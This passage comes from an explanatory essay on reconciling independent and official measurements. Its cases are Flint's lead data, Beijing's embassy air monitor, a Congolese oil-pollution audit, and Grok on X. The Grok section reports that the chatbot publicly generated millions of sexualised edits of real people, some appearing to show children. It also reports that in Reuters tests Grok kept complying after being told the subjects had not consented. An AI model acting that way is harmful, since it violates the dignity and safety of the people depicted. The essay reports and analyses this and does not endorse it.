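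- *Children’s Blood Lead Seasonality in Flint, Michigan (USA)* shows that blood lead peaks every summer, so a fair comparison has to use the same season. Between the third quarters of 2013 and 2014, the share of high results rose from 3.6% to about 7%.
- Winkler, in *What was the effect of the water supply change in Flint, MI*, summarises a 2019 study that reached the opposite conclusion. Average blood lead was lower while the city used river water than in two earlier periods.

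These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because blood lead levels in Flint had been falling for years. A long decline from other causes can continue while the water harms some children, and a citywide average may hide that harm.

The researchers who had helped expose the crisis also revised their view of it, writing in Undark (2020) that lead in the water had risen sharply in the first few months but hadn't been as bad as they first feared. By then they also had data from sewage works, which routinely measure the metals in their sludge, where some of the lead from a city's pipes ends up. *Lead release to potable water during the Flint, Michigan water crisis* (2019) found that the monthly amount of lead in the sludge closely matched the residents' results.

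By summer 2017 the official and independent figures agreed. The independent 90th percentile had fallen to 7.9 ppb, and the state reported 7 and 6 ppb that year. Pieper and colleagues mention that the state and the EPA criticised their first results, and that activists then attacked them for showing that the water was improving. Publishing both bad and good results will probably lose a monitor some allies, but it makes the good results more believable.

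### The embassy monitor in Beijing

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof and began posting hourly readings on Twitter. It measured fine particles (PM2.5), which the Chinese authorities didn't then report. The city published an index based on larger particles and other pollutants, averaged over a day and many stations, so the two sources could give very different impressions of the same afternoon even when both were correct.

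The scales differed too. In 2013, a daily average of 60 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre (µg/m³) was rated "unhealthy" on the American index and "good" on the Chinese one. People who compared only the labels might think one side was lying when both had measured the same amount of pollution.

Chinese officials complained to the embassy in 2009 that conflicting figures would confuse the public. In June 2012 Wu Xiaoqing, a deputy environment minister, said publicly that foreign missions should stop publishing air data. He argued that publishing it went against the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations and broke Chinese rules, and that one monitor couldn't represent a whole city. He was right about the single monitor, but the embassy's figure was still useful to anyone who lived nearby.

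By then, China had begun to adopt the embassy's measure. A national standard issued in February 2012 set PM2.5 limits of 75 µg/m³ over a day and 35 over a year, and 74 cities began to publish hourly readings in January 2013. Langkjær-Bain writes that the government "quickly backed down", but the minister's complaint came months after the new standard. Many Chinese people had also been campaigning online for PM2.5 data, so the embassy wasn't the only influence.

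Two studies compared the American and Chinese figures. *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012* (Stoerk, 2016) found that the city had reported suspiciously many days just below the pollution threshold for a "blue sky day". Blue sky days counted towards local officials' performance. The American embassy's data had no such cluster. The paper also tested both sets of readings against Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many natural measurements (about 30% begin with a 1). The embassy's readings fitted throughout, while the city's fitted poorly until the end of 2012 and well afterwards. *PM2.5 data reliability, consistency, and air quality assessment in five Chinese cities* (Liang and colleagues, 2016) found that readings from American diplomatic posts agreed closely with those from nearby official stations.

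Embassy monitors may have made the air cleaner. *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) estimated that PM2.5 fell by 2 to 4 µg/m³ in cities around the world after American embassies began publishing readings.

In March 2025, the US State Department stopped sharing data from its embassy monitors with the public, citing a lack of funds. It told embassies to keep the monitors running in case the money returned. Losing public access to the data may matter even in Beijing, where the official data had become reliable. Officials elsewhere in China had tampered with government monitors even after they were automated, and an outside monitor can detect tampering only if it is already running when the tampering starts.

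### A state audit in the Democratic Republic of Congo

A government may also have evidence that agrees with outside findings but not publish it. In December 2024 the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo ordered audits of Perenco, a French-British company that is the country's only oil producer. According to Mongabay (2025), one firm was to check the company's operations and declared production, and another its effect on the environment. Africa Intelligence's *Perenco sites wreak havoc on environment, secret audit reveals* (2026) reported on 25 June that the environmental audit blamed Perenco for contaminating soil and water. The government had not released that audit.

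On 27 July, Human Rights Watch's *DR Congo* (2026) linked Perenco to pollution that put nearby communities' health at risk. It found that the company burned gas and oil waste close to homes and that spills had polluted soil and riverbeds. Two days later, the hydrocarbons ministry answered a question about the report by sharing preliminary findings from the audit, according to Reuters' *Congo audit finds pollution linked to French-British oil firm's operations, ministry says* (2026). On 31 July, a ministry official said in an interview that these findings "corroborate Human Rights Watch's conclusions", according to Human Rights Watch's *DR Congo Official Confirms Oil Pollution Findings* (2026).

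Perenco told Reuters that no independently verifiable technical evidence supported the allegations, and that it was too early to draw conclusions from an unfinished audit. The African Energy Chamber, an industry group, called the criticism part of a pattern of "smear campaigns" by NGOs.

The official's confirmation is useful but limited. The ministry described harm to air and soil, while groundwater samples were still being tested. It gave Reuters no details of the pollutants, so outsiders could not check whether the two investigations had found similar amounts. The government may also have an interest in the result, because it said it might seek clean-up and penalties from Perenco. The ministry expected the final audit by the end of September and promised to publish it, but no publication had been reported by early December. Until the audit is published, Perenco's complaint about verification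 is partly fair, and the government could answer it by releasing the measurements.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply to posts on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them without xAI's logs.

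The CCDH, the non-profit that X sued in 2023, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted on X in the 11 days to 8 January 2026. An AI classifier labelled about 13,000 of them (65%) as photorealistic sexualised images of people. The CCDH also identified 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the full set (4.62 million ÷ 20,000), so the estimated totals are about 3 million sexualised images of people and 23,000 that appeared to show children.

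Sampling error is small for the larger figure, about 30,000 images either way at 95% confidence. The figure for images of children is based on 101 cases, so its margin is about 20%, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images.

Classifier errors could matter more. The CCDH reported an F1 score of 95% for its classifier. This score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that the classifier finds, so it doesn't show which kind of error is more common. The true total could range from about 2.7 million, if every error was a false alarm, to about 3.3 million, if every error was a missed case. The conclusion that Grok produced millions of such images holds across that range, provided the score was accurate.

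The definition is easier to dispute. The CCDH counted images of people in swimwear and underwear without examining what users had asked for. If a model posted her own bikini photograph and asked for a new background, the resulting image would count. The study can't show how many of the 3 million images were made without the subject's consent, which is what most people were worried about.

*The New York Times* separately estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had earlier found that 53% of 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing. The three shares differ, but all show that producing such images was a common use of the tool rather than abuse by a few users.

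X said that it removed illegal content and would punish users who asked Grok to make it, while xAI sent reporters an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". On 9 January X limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said that Grok's account would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Musk wrote the same day that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. His statement doesn't contradict the CCDH's count, since an image can sexualise a child who isn't naked, but a reader could easily take it as a denial of the whole problem.

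Reuters then tested the restrictions. Its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues, and often told it that the person hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a later one. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was posting fewer such images. The changes therefore seem to have worked best where outsiders could see the results. A new count of public posts would have shown a large improvement even though users could still make the images in private.

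Some regulators acted before the large counts came out on 22 January. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, had opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general had ordered xAI to stop on 16 January. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. A few dozen examples can be enough to start an investigation when the images are plainly illegal or abusive. The counts are more useful for judging how large the problem was and whether a fix reduced it.

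### What to expect after publishing

A monitor who contradicts an official figure can expect one or more of five responses, often several at once. For example, China was adopting the embassy's measure while a minister was still attacking it.

| Response | Example | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Michigan's advice to "relax" | Publish the raw results and invite someone else to repeat the test |
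| Attack on the method or the monitor | Wu's objection to a single monitor; the oil lobby's talk of smears | Test any specific criticism of the method, and disclose funding |
| Quiet correction | X's restrictions on Grok, announced without a count of past images | Save the original evidence and retest, including in places the public can't see |
| Adoption | China's limits for PM2.5 | Keep the independent measurements going for comparison |
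| Loss of access | The end of public data from US embassies | Keep copies, and have a second method that needs nobody's permission |

None of these responses shows who is right. An honest agency would also criticise a bad study, and a company may restrict a product to calm the public even if the critics' figures are wrong. Specific objections deserve more attention than general ones, such as accusations of a smear, because they are easier to test. Wu's point about one monitor raised the question of whether nearby official stations had similar readings, which researchers could check.

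The public benefits most when officials adopt the independent figures, but this can make the monitors less independent. Flint's new mayor brought in Marc Edwards, who led the Virginia Tech team, to oversee the city's water testing, and the EPA paid for three of the team's later rounds of sampling. This gave the team influence and money but also made it partly responsible for the official response. A city in that position could pay another group to repeat some of the tests.

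### How to reconcile two figures

Official and independent monitors can often find out why they disagree without settling who is more trustworthy. They could work through six steps:

1. Check that both figures measure the same thing, in the same units. PM2.5 isn't the same as an air quality index, and users aren't the same as messages.
2. Check that they cover the same people, places and dates.
3. Exchange lists of everything left out, with the reasons, and recalculate both figures with those cases included.
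4. Use both methods on the same samples, and have someone independent judge the cases where they differ.
5. Change one difference at a time to see how much of the gap each one explains.
6. Look for evidence that neither side controls, such as blood tests or sewage sludge.

Michigan now has a good precedent for the third step. The Michigan DEQ's *90th Percentile Lead & Copper Calculation*, a public document about Flint's tests in the first half of 2018, explains how officials decided which samples were valid. If the state had published something similar in 2015, readers would have seen at once that two exclusions had decided the result.

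Side-by-side tests can show that two conflicting figures are both right. *Tracking reduction of water lead levels in two homes* (Mantha, Tang and colleagues, 2020) compared samples that the EPA and Virginia Tech took at the same two Flint houses. The EPA ran the kitchen tap at a normal rate to find out how much lead people were drinking. Virginia Tech ran an outdoor tap about five times as fast to find out how much loose lead remained in the pipes. A house could therefore do well on the EPA's test and badly on Virginia Tech's.

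The gap between the Grok estimates can be partly broken down by cause. The CCDH's total was 1.2 million images higher than the newspaper's. Applying the newspaper's 41% to the CCDH's slightly longer period raises the newspaper's total from 1.8 million to 1.9 million, so the different dates explain only about 0.1 million of the gap. The other 1.1 million must come from what each side counted as sexualised, whom it included, and how its classifier worked. The two teams would have to label the same images to separate those causes.

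Units can create a disagreement where none exists. Suppose a developer reports that 0.05% of messages show signs of a harm, while an outside study finds that it affects 0.5% of users. The outsider's figure looks ten times higher. But if a million users send 100 messages each, there are 100 million messages, and 0.05% of them is 50,000. If each affected user accounts for 10 flagged messages, those messages come from 5,000 people, or 0.5% of users. The two figures agree exactly. In general:

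share of messages = share of users × flagged messages per affected user ÷ average messages per user

If 0.5% of users are affected, with an average of 10 flagged messages each, and users send an average of 100 messages, then 0.5% × 10 ÷ 100, or 0.05%, of messages are flagged. The user rate and the message rate are then consistent. If affected users averaged only two flagged messages each, the developer's 0.05% would imply 25,000 affected users, or 2.5%, and the figures would really disagree. An outsider can't tell these cases apart without both averages. OpenAI has published rates for both users and messages, which makes this kind of check possible, but a developer that gives only a message rate should publish the averages as well.

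Reconciling the figures takes time, and people may be at risk in the meantime. In Flint, the Virginia Tech team advised residents to filter their water or flush their pipes before drinking it while the state insisted the water was safe. If the team had been wrong, some households would have bought filters they didn't need. The state's mistake left children drinking lead-contaminated water for longer. A developer that disputes an outside finding about suicidal users could similarly make crisis help more prominent while the two sides compare their data, and reverse the change if the finding is wrong.
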